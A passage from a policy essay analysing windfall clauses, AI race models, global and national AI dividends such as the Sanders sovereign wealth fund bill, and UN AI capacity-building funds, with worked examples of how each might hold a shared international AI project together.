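Even if arriving early gave no advantage, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule on speed, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. Sharing also matters less if the technology is safer to begin with. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, instead of 91%. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

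Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies prize-sharing to two states and arrives at an even larger share. Let *V* be the value of the AI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *q* the probability that it is safe and *D* the damage that each state suffers if it isn't. The state that deploys second receives a share *r* of the value. The payoffs are

$$\text{first: } (1-r)qV-(1-q)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{second: } rqV-(1-q)D$$

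The expected damage, (1 − *q*)*D*, appears in both payoffs. It therefore drops out when a state compares going first with going second, however terrible the damage would be. Tan concludes that fear of catastrophe won't stop a race that has already begun, and that the states will deploy too early unless the second one gets at least

$$r^{*}=\frac{(1-q)D}{I+2(1-q)D}$$

With a deployment cost of 1, damage of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, this share is 40%. It rises to about 49% if the damage is 100, and approaches 50% as the damage grows.

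The cancellation depends on assuming that holding back does not affect whether the other state deploys an unsafe system. This bleak assumption conflicts with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm can pause because it trusts its rival's fear of disaster. Tan's result is still a useful warning that the payments may be too small. Tan describes a windfall clause as a treaty that guarantees something to the runner-up, but the 2020 proposal is a private contract for the benefit of humanity. Suppose an American company gave away 18% of its profits and a trust divided the money equally among everyone alive. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so its citizens would get about 3% of the profits, far less than 40%.

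### When the players are states

A state can lose more than money in an AI race. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to be market share or economic power as well as profit, but they assume that the winner can give part of it away. A government that mainly fears military domination by the winner would still have high enmity after the pledge. Tan wants to combine inspections with a shared prize, because if two states could monitor each other's progress, the one behind might rush out an unsafe system when it saw that its rival was about to finish.

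The effect of a shared prize is easier to see in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A guaranteed share for the loser would reduce *W* and so make racing less worthwhile. As in Tan's model, though, the share has to reach the losing country.

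Most states have no frontier laboratory and no safety level to choose, but they do decide whom to join or supply. If the developers in two rival blocs have all signed the same clause, with the same beneficiaries, a third country's stake in which bloc wins shrinks by the pledged share. With a pledge of 49%, it cares about half as much as before. The country then has less reason to help a rival of the shared project, but also less reason to help the shared project itself. The clause therefore eases competition between the blocs without giving other countries a reason to stay loyal to either.

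A pledge could do more for stability if it also bound any project that defectors started. In the earlier example, three states produced 1,000 together, any two could produce 800 by leaving, and the shortfall was 200. If every project had to give away half of what it produced, to be shared equally among the three states, two defectors would keep 400 and get back two-thirds of the other 400, about 667 in total. An equal split inside the shared project would give them the same amount, so no pair would gain by leaving, and the shared project would need no outside money.

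This result holds only if the pledged money comes back to the three states. If it went to the rest of the world, two defectors would keep 400 between them, the three states would need 600 to stay together, and the shared project would have only 500 left to divide. The defectors must also have signed the pledge. If only the shared project had signed, two states could leave and keep the full 800. A rival project may not exist yet when the others sign, and its founders would have a strong incentive to start it without a windfall clause.

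### Who chooses where the donations go

Everything so far assumes that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that in practice the winning company's chief executive would choose the causes. Take a founder who owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, the founder effectively owns 10% of the profits. With a clause that takes half, the founder has 5% to spend freely and may also direct the 50% that goes to charity. Many technology executives have strong political interests and disagree with one another. For them, control of a huge charitable fund could be worth more than the personal income they gave up, and they would be alarmed at the thought of a rival controlling it. The clause would also reduce what the losers earned from any shares they held in the winning company.

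In the race model, this could make the race more dangerous than it would be without the clause. The earlier examples used a leader that is 0.3 ahead and a pledge of 49%. If whoever wins likes its own choice of causes as much as keeping the money, and the loser rates those causes at 0.8 on the enmity scale, the loser's effective enmity rises from 0.5 to about 0.65 and the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.46.

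One reader replied that the original proposal sends the money to a trust outside the developer's control, which is a fair description of the 2020 designs. The post's author answered that no company was known to have set up such a trust, and that if one did, its executives would have great influence over the trust's make-up. The same worry applies to the public benefit fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026, which the company would wholly own.

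Board supervision might not help much, since the post argues that many technology founders hold special voting shares or fill their boards with friends. The reader who mentioned the trust also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. The author agreed that this would weaken the chief executive's incentive to race, but thought that shareholders who already gave to charity might treat the money as their own, as if there were no clause.

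The post's main remedy is for every company to name the same beneficiaries in advance. The winner would then gain no power over the money, and the losers would have no reason to fear how the winner might spend it. This complicates O'Keefe and colleagues' aim of having the distributor consider developers' interests so that developers feel comfortable signing. Causes that please one developer may put off its competitors, and the pledge reduces the pressure to race only if the likely losers also value the donations.

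The post considers several possible recipients, including the United Nations, the American government and the investors in all AI companies, though paying the investors would probably break competition law. It also suggests paying everyone in the world an equal amount. The payment would have to be in cash, because a body that spent the money on people's behalf would again have to choose the causes. The post acknowledges that this could be hard to carry out.

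## Global AI dividends paid to people

A global AI dividend would pay cash directly to individuals instead of going through governments or charities. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes regular payments to which every person would have a legal claim. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that grew out of a project at the Future of Life Institute and shares its name with one of the distributors in the 2020 windfall clause report. In *The Windfall Trust*, the institute describes a fund in which everyone born on earth would own a share.

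Yelizarova describes a future in which AI does more and more of the valuable work, wages fall behind, and most of the gains go to AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud providers and the companies that automate fastest. In this future, poorer countries lose the export jobs they had counted on, and their tax base is too small to support the people who lose work. She thinks the world should have a plan ready, though she doesn't present this scenario as a forecast.

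### Raising the money

*How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* is a shorter proposal from Equal Right, a campaigning nonprofit. Its author says Claude helped to draft it. The proposal lists six ways to finance a Global AI Commons Fund and recommends combining several, so that the fund doesn't depend on one company or sector. Developers of large AI models would pay 10% to 15% of their revenues above $1 billion. Chipmakers would pay a tax on advanced AI chips, and data-centre operators a surcharge on their electricity or revenues. Companies would pay a royalty for training models on public-domain or scraped material, and a contribution based on the wages they saved by replacing workers. The fund could also take shares in AI companies, and governments could tax the extra profits that established firms such as Google and Microsoft make from AI.

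A levy on revenue is harder to avoid than a windfall clause, which depends on reported profits. A developer with $21 billion in revenue and no profit would owe nothing under the clause, but $2 billion to $3 billion under Equal Right's levy. The levy could therefore raise money while states are still deciding which project to join. It would also take cash from companies that are losing money.

Yelizarova considers four sources of money for the fund: a stricter windfall clause, shares in AI companies, payments by the companies that use AI, and national taxes. Shares give the fund a legal claim that is harder to evade, but somebody has to acquire them early and guess correctly which companies will prosper. Under the third option, AI providers would refuse their best systems to any large company that automated much of its workforce and didn't pay into the fund. She admits that this would work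 only as long as the providers acted together.

Equal Right's plan depends mostly on taxes, and no world body can levy them. National legislatures would have to collect the money and send much of it abroad. They would also worry about losing investment. In Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes giving ordinary people a share of the world's profits. He warns that capital flight could devastate a country that tried this alone, and he thinks it would take an international agreement.

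*The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a small charge at data centres' electricity meters, because the meters stay in place even when tenants change. Companies would also sign a version of the windfall clause that starts when annual profits reach 0.25% of gross world product, or about $275 billion by the post's estimate. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, if sustained for a year, would already exceed that threshold.

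### Holding the fund and finding the recipients

Yelizarova imagines something like a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), but held on behalf of humanity. She compares two existing funds to show why the legal form matters. Alaska pays every resident a dividend from its oil wealth, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year, but residents don't own the fund and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues. Tribal law protects their entitlement, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. Yelizarova wants the global dividend to be closer to the Cherokee model.

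She also cites Russia as a warning. After the fall of the Soviet Union, it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't understand what they had, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich. A global fund could repeat this if it handed out tradable shares, but would avoid it by keeping the shares and paying out the income.

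The two proposals differ on who should be paid first. Yelizarova would start with the poorest communities and widen the scheme as the fund grew. Equal Right would pay every eligible citizen unconditionally and invest the rest of the money in retraining, public services and local economies. It does not specify whether "every citizen" means citizens of a state, a country or the world.

Neither proposal explains how a fund would identify eight billion people and pay each of them once. It would need a register that included people without identity documents or bank accounts, excluded duplicates and invented names, and recorded births and deaths. In most countries the government keeps the best records and regulates the banks and mobile-payment companies, so even a fund meant to bypass governments would need governments' help. Costs also matter when payments are small. If checking and paying each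 person cost $5 a year, that would use up a tenth of a $50 dividend.

Paying everyone avoids having to decide whose jobs AI has affected. Anthropic has said that its public benefit fund might pay such groups, but Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express, in *From Carnegie to Claude*, that these people may be hard to identify.

Who would govern a global fund is just as open. Yelizarova stresses the need for public trust and leaves the institution's design for later work. Equal Right asks only for a "governed fund" with a mandate to pay the dividend.

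### The American plans of 2026

The most detailed plans for AI dividends would pay only Americans. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth driven by AI (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, 2026). The fund would hold long-term investments in AI developers and companies that adopt AI, and its returns would go directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide how to provide the initial money. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving 5% of OpenAI to a national fund and encouraging other AI companies to do the same (RTTNews, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026).

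Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would require ten times that share. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics, so it would cover Nvidia as well as the laboratories. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the government half of its equity. Companies with other lines of business would first have to separate them from their AI business.

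Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists supplied by Congress, would manage the fund, vote its shares and place representatives on company boards. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that direct payments could start at more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America.

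That estimate assumes that Congress would spend the whole 5% on cash payments and that the fund could raise the cash. The Act forbids payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Munis (2026) points out in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that OpenAI, Anthropic and many other valuable AI companies were not profitable. If the companies in the fund paid dividends worth 1% of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per American. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That is true, but people could come to rely on a payment that then fell with the stock market.

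The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted. It went to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it. In August, the legislative database BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that referral as the bill's latest action and Sanders as its only sponsor.

President Trump likes the general idea but had announced no AI fund by late November. He ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, and in June 2026 his officials held early talks with AI companies about donating shares, possibly to finance a household dividend. Munis cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to put the shares into a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. According to the Cato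 Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the White House realised that a wealth fund would need approval from Congress and began buying stakes one company at a time instead. Cato counted 41 companies, though more than half of the deals had only been announced. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), Trump said on 23 November he would have loved a stake in Nvidia, but he proposed no terms.

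### $1,000 at home or $42 worldwide

Sanders's estimated payout is 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion a year. Divided among the world's 8.3 billion people, that is about $42 per person a year. The table compares this with other sums, starting with the 2060 example from the windfall clause proposal, which is in 2010 dollars.

| Source of the money | Amount per year | Shared among | Each person gets |
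|---|---|---|---|
| Example windfall payment in 2060 | $488 billion | 10 billion people | $49 |
| Sanders's fund | $350 billion | about 340 million Americans | just over $1,000 |
| Sanders's fund | $350 billion | everyone in the world | $42 |
| Sanders's fund | $350 billion | the poorest tenth of the world | $420 |
| Equal Right's revenue levy, if it raised $50 billion | $50 billion | everyone in the world | $6 |
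| 5% of a $100 billion Anthropic fund | $5 billion | everyone in the world | $0.60 |
| Windfall payment by Nvidia at its latest rate of profit | $2 billion | everyone in the world | $0.24 |

Equal Right expects its levy to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at the industry's current size, so $50 billion is a plausible middle figure. The Anthropic row is based on the $2 trillion valuation that investors had in mind before the company's stock market debut in November. Even so, the payment would be less than the cost of sending it.

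These figures support Yelizarova's plan to start with the poorest. A payment of $420 a year would matter a great deal to someone in the poorest tenth of humanity, while people in Seoul or Toronto would hardly notice $42. But a fund that started with the poorest would pay nothing for years to citizens of the countries that could build a rival AI project, which are mostly rich.

National and global dividends also compete, because Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and an equal global dividend would send about 96 cents of every dollar abroad. If Congress passed Sanders's bill but gave just a tenth of the payout to other countries, each American would lose about $100 a year and each person elsewhere would gain about $4.40, which few politicians would want to defend to voters.

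Both kinds of dividend would also draw on the same companies. If the American government took half of a company's shares, a global fund could take a large stake only by leaving the original investors with very little. The United States is also far better placed than a global fund to enforce its claim. According to the summary of the Act, companies couldn't escape the tax by moving offshore if they were still managed from the United States or kept mostly the same shareholders. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that a state that owns shares receives dividends wherever the company does business, so under Sanders's plan, customers in Kenya or Brazil would help pay for cheques to Americans.

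The findings in the national fund's bill include that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments go only to people in America. Equal Right uses the same reasoning to argue for a worldwide fund, which is more consistent.

Private donors have also tended to give within their own country. Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America", worth about $10.7 billion in all, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In May Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press that she hoped everyone around the world would share in AI's prosperity, Boston 25 News reported. In November Bessent said an unnamed Anthropic founder would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, which serve American citizens, according to CNA's *Anthropic founder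 to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*.

### A survey in 64 countries

In *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports a survey on AI wealth that it ran with the Windfall Trust. The 1,041 participants, from 64 countries, answered questions and voted on one another's written opinions. They were not a representative sample. The organisers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. Most lived in cities and used AI often.

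When participants were asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data used in training. The first answer suits a global dividend best, because it gives a claim to people whom AI has not harmed. Asked which regions to serve first, 64% of participants picked the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty.

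Their answers about cash seem contradictory. If AI automated many jobs in their community, 57% would want free public services and only 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash sent straight to people and only 9% chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them. That would fit with two other results, that 56% distrusted their government to do what is right and that corruption was the most common worry about such a fund. The two questions also describe different situations, and someone could sensibly want a clinic from their local government and cash from a distant fund.

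52% wanted a small team of experts to run the fund at first, and 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. Nearly half wanted council members chosen mainly for their expertise, 34% preferred elections, and only 11% wanted governments to appoint them. Under these preferences, governments would have little say over a fund that depended on their records, payment systems and probably their taxes.

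### Whether cash would influence governments

A dividend paid to people could give their government a reason to stay in a shared AI project, because voters would want to keep the money. If millions of households received a share of the project's profits, a leader who wanted to join a rival would have to explain why the payments might shrink. The dividend could also reach people whom a deal between governments leaves worse off, such as the farmers who must make way for the Philippine industrial hub. A government could also gain by cutting its own benefit payments as the dividend grew, although that would annoy the same voters.

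At $42 per person a year, none of these effects looks strong. A farming family of five would receive $210, which is poor compensation for losing its land. Kazakhstan's roughly 20 million people would receive about $850 million, compared with $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in the country in 2025. The Netherlands, whose lithography machines every advanced chipmaker needs, would get about $760 million for its 18 million people. If the dividend were unconditional, a leader who defected could also promise voters that they would keep it and receive the rival's offer as well.

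Rivals may be offering jobs, which voters may prefer to cash. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. Governments that compete for allies already promise factories and training places. A government that answers to few voters can ignore what its people prefer, or treat payments from a foreign fund as interference and block them.

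There is better reason to think a financial stake influences the government that owns it. An essay in Prospect argues that a state with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed and would hesitate to regulate them. Its example is Norway, which still issues oil and gas licences in the Arctic while its petroleum fund holds more than $390,000 for every citizen. Norway had good reasons to drill before it had a fund, so the example is only suggestive. Norway's fund is also far larger per person than Sanders's $7 trillion, which would be about $840 each if divided among everyone alive.

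A national AI fund could have a similar effect on the United States, the member a shared project would most need to keep. Sanders hopes for the opposite, since his commissioners could use their votes to slow AI down. But they would also manage the source of a $1,000 payment to every American. Sharing the companies' profits with other members of the project would reduce that payment, and voters would know who was responsible for the reduction.

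## International funds to build AI capacity

In the first half of 2026 the United Nations asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their priorities in governing AI, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

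A fund that pays countries to build AI capacity might suit a shared AI project better than a dividend would. It would deal with governments, which decide what project a country joins, and it could start spending years before any company earned a windfall. But a country keeps the engineers it has trained, and they could work for a rival project as easily as for the shared one.

### The United Nations plan

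In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts, recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month, UN member states also adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity. His response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), is still the most detailed plan for such a fund.

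The "floor" is what Guterres calls a minimum irreducible AI capacity. It consists of a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and some cooperation with other countries. A country at this level could try out AI in its public services, write its own rules and take a useful part in international negotiations. It would mostly adapt existing models, because training new ones costs too much. Guterres expects the minimum to be similar in size everywhere at first, despite differences in population and wealth.

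Local data matters because models perform poorly in languages that are rare in their training data. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation finding that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language.

The plan sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, very few AI specialists and usually no AI strategy. In tier 1, universities or ministries have some basic computing equipment, and a small group of professionals runs early trials in fields such as health and farming. Tier 2 countries have national data centres or similar facilities, and tier 3 countries use AI widely across the economy. Only tier 4 countries develop foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on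 which most AI products depend.

The fund would mainly move countries from tier 0 to tier 1, and help some of them towards tier 2. Many would start from very little. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

Guterres estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could support "a cohort of countries" over two to four years. He doesn't specify how many countries, or what the minimum would cost in each. Recipients would mostly come from the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If all 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. The five American companies that may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 would, at that rate, spend $3 billion in less than two days.

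By February 2026 the target was $3 billion, the top of that range. Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*).

### Raising and spending the money

Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money as voluntary grants. Because many governments are short of money, the United Nations also considers less common sources.

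Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, they would need to include $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower rate. One of the plan's models is the airline ticket charge that helps finance Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, but at that pace the AI fund would take more than 20 years to reach its target. Air passengers also have to pay the charge, whereas a platform could stop donating at any time.

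Another option is to borrow against future donations, as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, does. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, Gavi spends the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. In its first five years this arrangement nearly doubled the money Gavi had available. With similar bonds, a shared AI project could pay states before they chose sides. A windfall clause could hardly support such bonds, since a signatory may never earn enough to owe anything.

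Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent sum on AI. This would relieve the country's budget quickly, but creditors would choose which countries benefit. Other suggestions include contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants, and public money to reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. Private investment is unlikely to reach the poorest countries until they have the minimum capacity, because the returns are too low.

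Technology companies could contribute services instead of cash. They might supply computing credits or training courses at cost or below market prices in return for access to new markets and skilled workers.

A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and recipients' representatives would run the fund, and independent technical panels would assess projects. It could pay some grants in stages as countries reached agreed milestones, such as training a certain number of specialists or setting up a computing centre. The model for this is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. A country that missed a milestone could lose its next payment, but there would be no penalty for joining a rival AI project.

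The fund could also close once it had met its goals. That is sensible for development aid, which aims to help countries stop needing it. But a payment that keeps a state in a shared project has to continue for as long as the state could gain by leaving. A country that had reached tier 1 would have no further payments to lose by leaving.

### Promises and payments

In September 2025, Guterres promised to begin consultations with governments and possible donors soon (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). Ten months later, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that the fund would not be set up until September 2026 and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). No government, company or foundation appears to have announced a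 contribution by December 2026.

A less expensive part of the plan has gone ahead. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports that a UN-backed network for AI capacity-building began in Geneva in July 2026. Networks like this can share courses and expertise, but they cannot replace several billion dollars in funding.

The politics of the fund are difficult. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting international discussion "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was speaking about AI talks in general, but a government with that attitude is an unlikely donor to the fund. In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and objections from the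 United States and the European Union. Zambia said it abstained because developing countries had no secured resources to participate properly in the next UN dialogue on AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). If Zambia is right, the UN has not yet found the money even for poorer countries to take part in talks.

Some regions have announced larger funds. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched a €200 billion AI investment programme. That July, the United Nations warned that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Many existing funds also focused on a single country or part of a region. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

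The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. They hoped to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and create up to 40 million jobs in Africa, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). That is $250 per job, so the partners must be counting on the wider use of AI to create most of the jobs indirectly. By October they expected 25 million jobs and described their aim as coordinating $1 billion a year for ten years, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*. This aim is easier to meet than raising $10 billion, because the coordinated total could include loans and investments that would have happened anyway.

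The initiative will begin in five countries and expand to 20 by the end of 2027. In each country the partners will look for places where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring in investors. In October they were still inviting governments, development banks and philanthropists to join, and they had not said how much anyone had committed or spent.

The United Arab Emirates has moved faster with its $1 billion AI for Development initiative, which it launched in November 2025 to finance AI projects in Africa. A year later, an official from the Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which runs the initiative, said slightly more than 10% of the money was "being currently deployed". Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) explains that the office finances Emirati exporters, sometimes by lending to the governments that buy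 from them. In The Guardian Nigeria's *UAE launches $1bn initiative to advance digital infrastructure in Africa*, the head of the office's parent fund says one aim is to empower Emirati companies. An African government may therefore owe money to Abu Dhabi and depend on an Emirati supplier, so the initiative is worth less to that government than a $1 billion grant would be. For the UAE, one of the middle powers building AI, the initiative is a good way to win customers.

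On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) endorsed an accelerator to spread access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific. EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026) links the accelerator to a wider aid plan of more than $85 million.

| Fund | Money announced | Money committed or spent by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion target | No known contributions |
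| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | No public figure |
| UAE's AI for Development | $1 billion | A little over $100 million "being deployed" |
| Quad aid plan, including the AI accelerator | More than $85 million | No public figure for spending |

Philanthropy does not yet fill the gap. Khaleej Times reports that a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and partners estimates that less than 1% of AI investment goes to social impact. The paper also finds that most grants last one to three years, while the institutions needed to sustain AI take about a decade to build.

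Of these programmes, only the UAE's has a public figure for money in use, and that money mostly helps a supplier's exporters. Political interest seems to get money moving sooner than the general wish to close the divide in AI capacity. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to pay states to stay in a shared project, but a rival would find the money to attract them in the same way.

### Sharing resources, access or profits

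Capacity funds are only one way to share AI's benefits. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues distinguish three: giving countries the resources to develop AI, giving them access to finished systems, and giving them part of the financial proceeds.

**Resources** include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. They are most useful to a country that wants to shape the technology instead of just buying it. Skills also remain useful when models become obsolete. But training people and building data centres take years, and the leading states may not want to share their most valuable inputs. American export controls, for example, limit who can buy advanced chips. Sharing resources more widely could also help someone build a dangerous system or bring another competitor into the race.

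**Access** can mean an ordinary app, a connection that lets other software use a company's model, or an open model that anyone can download. It is the quickest to provide, and it lets a poor country benefit from a frontier model without paying to develop one. It may need little help from governments, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries. But people without computers or reliable internet still gain little. A company can also cut off access to a model on its own servers, though not to an open model that people have already downloaded.

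**Financial proceeds** could come from companies' profits or from taxes. Cash is the most flexible form of sharing, since a country that needs electricity more than AI can spend the money on power stations. It also avoids handing over sensitive technology directly, although a government could use the money to buy chips. But there may be no profits to share for years, and cash alone gives the recipient no influence over how AI develops.

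Dennis and colleagues suggest starting now with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Most of what the UN fund would buy is help of this kind. They think more ambitious schemes need further negotiation, partly because supporters of benefit sharing have different goals. For example, a government seeking allies may like the influence it gains by supplying AI, which a recipient seeking independence may see as coercion.

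### Whether capacity helps a state to leave

The earlier three-state example helps show when these kinds of help would hold a project together. Without help, the project falls 200 short of what it needs to keep all three states. The table adds help provided and paid for by an outside party.

| Help given to each state | Project produces | Any pair could produce outside | Needed to keep everyone | Shortfall |
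|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Capacity worth 50 inside or outside the project | 1,150 | 900 | 1,350 | 200 |
| Capacity worth 20 inside and 50 outside | 1,060 | 900 | 1,350 | 290 |
| Access worth 50 inside, which states lose by leaving | 1,150 | 800 | 1,200 | 50 |

Capacity that is equally useful inside and outside the project makes all three states richer but doesn't change the shortfall. The project's value rises by 150, but each pair of states also gains 100 outside it, which raises the value needed to keep all three in the project by the same 150.

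AI capacity that is more useful outside the shared project than inside it makes the project less stable. This could easily happen, because a large project with plenty of engineers and chips would gain little from a few more, while a small rival might badly need them. Suppliers of civilian nuclear technology have had a similar worry, since reactor skills can also help a weapons programme.

Access that ends when a state leaves works as well as a conditional payment of the same value, and may work better if states come to rely on it. Suppose they stopped developing their own AI, and any two of them could then produce only 700 by leaving together. The three states would need 1,050 in total to stay, and the project would have 1,150, so there would no longer be a shortfall.

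But the threat of losing access is weaker if states can get it from another supplier. If a rival offered access worth 40 to each state that left, a pair could produce 880 outside, and the shortfall would rise from 50 to 170. Open models create the same problem even if no rival makes an offer. They also make skills more useful to a state that leaves, because a country with good engineers can run and adapt a downloaded model by itself. The UN plan has a good reason to recommend open models for poorer countries, which is that they save time and money, but the fund would then be teaching countries to manage without the supplier whose access was meant to keep them in the project.

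One reply is that the planned capacity is far too small to support a rival at the frontier. A country that moved from tier 0 to tier 1 might have a university computing centre and a few hundred specialists. It would have to climb three more tiers to build a foundation model. Even if all the likely recipients left the project together and took the whole $3 billion, they would have only a small fraction of the several hundred billion dollars that a middle-power effort in robotics and industrial AI might cost.

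This reply is convincing about new frontier projects, but less so about joining an existing one. A poorer state's outside option is usually to side with a superpower, for example by joining China's WAICO, and even modest capacity could make the state a more valuable partner. Reliable electricity and a data centre would let it host a rival's systems, and trained officials could compare competing offers and bargain for better terms. These gains would be small next to what the superpowers already offer, so the UN fund is unlikely to affect stability much in either direction.

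Richer countries pose a more serious problem. The UN fund would not serve South Korea, the Netherlands or Canada, but a shared project might give them computing power and training methods as a reward for joining. Abecassis and colleagues think the middle powers could probably build frontier models together within a few years. If so, more chips and knowledge of the project's methods would help them do it sooner, and the project could not take that knowledge back. It therefore has more reason to share access with these members while keeping control of the resources.

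### The objection to dependence

Recipients have good reasons to dislike such an arrangement. The United Nations warns that countries without help could end up only consuming AI designed elsewhere or supplying raw materials for it. Cuba told the UN committee in November that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and making its rules. The Emirati fund finances exports, but even Mansoor Al Mansoori, an executive at the Emirati company G42, said at the forum in Abu Dhabi that development is about more than transferring technology.

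Dennis and colleagues argue that if most countries rely on foreign AI for economic growth and public services, they will have little influence over how the technology develops. They add that a powerful supplier could threaten to cut off these countries' access in order to win concessions on other matters, such as a trade dispute or a UN vote.

A state that expects such threats will value the access less. If each state in the example saw a 40% chance of losing its access even if it remained loyal, access worth 50 would be worth only 30 to it, and the shortfall would be 110 instead of 50. A cautious government might also pay for a second supplier or a national model that it would otherwise not have wanted, which would improve its outside option and reduce the dependence that the project was trying to increase.

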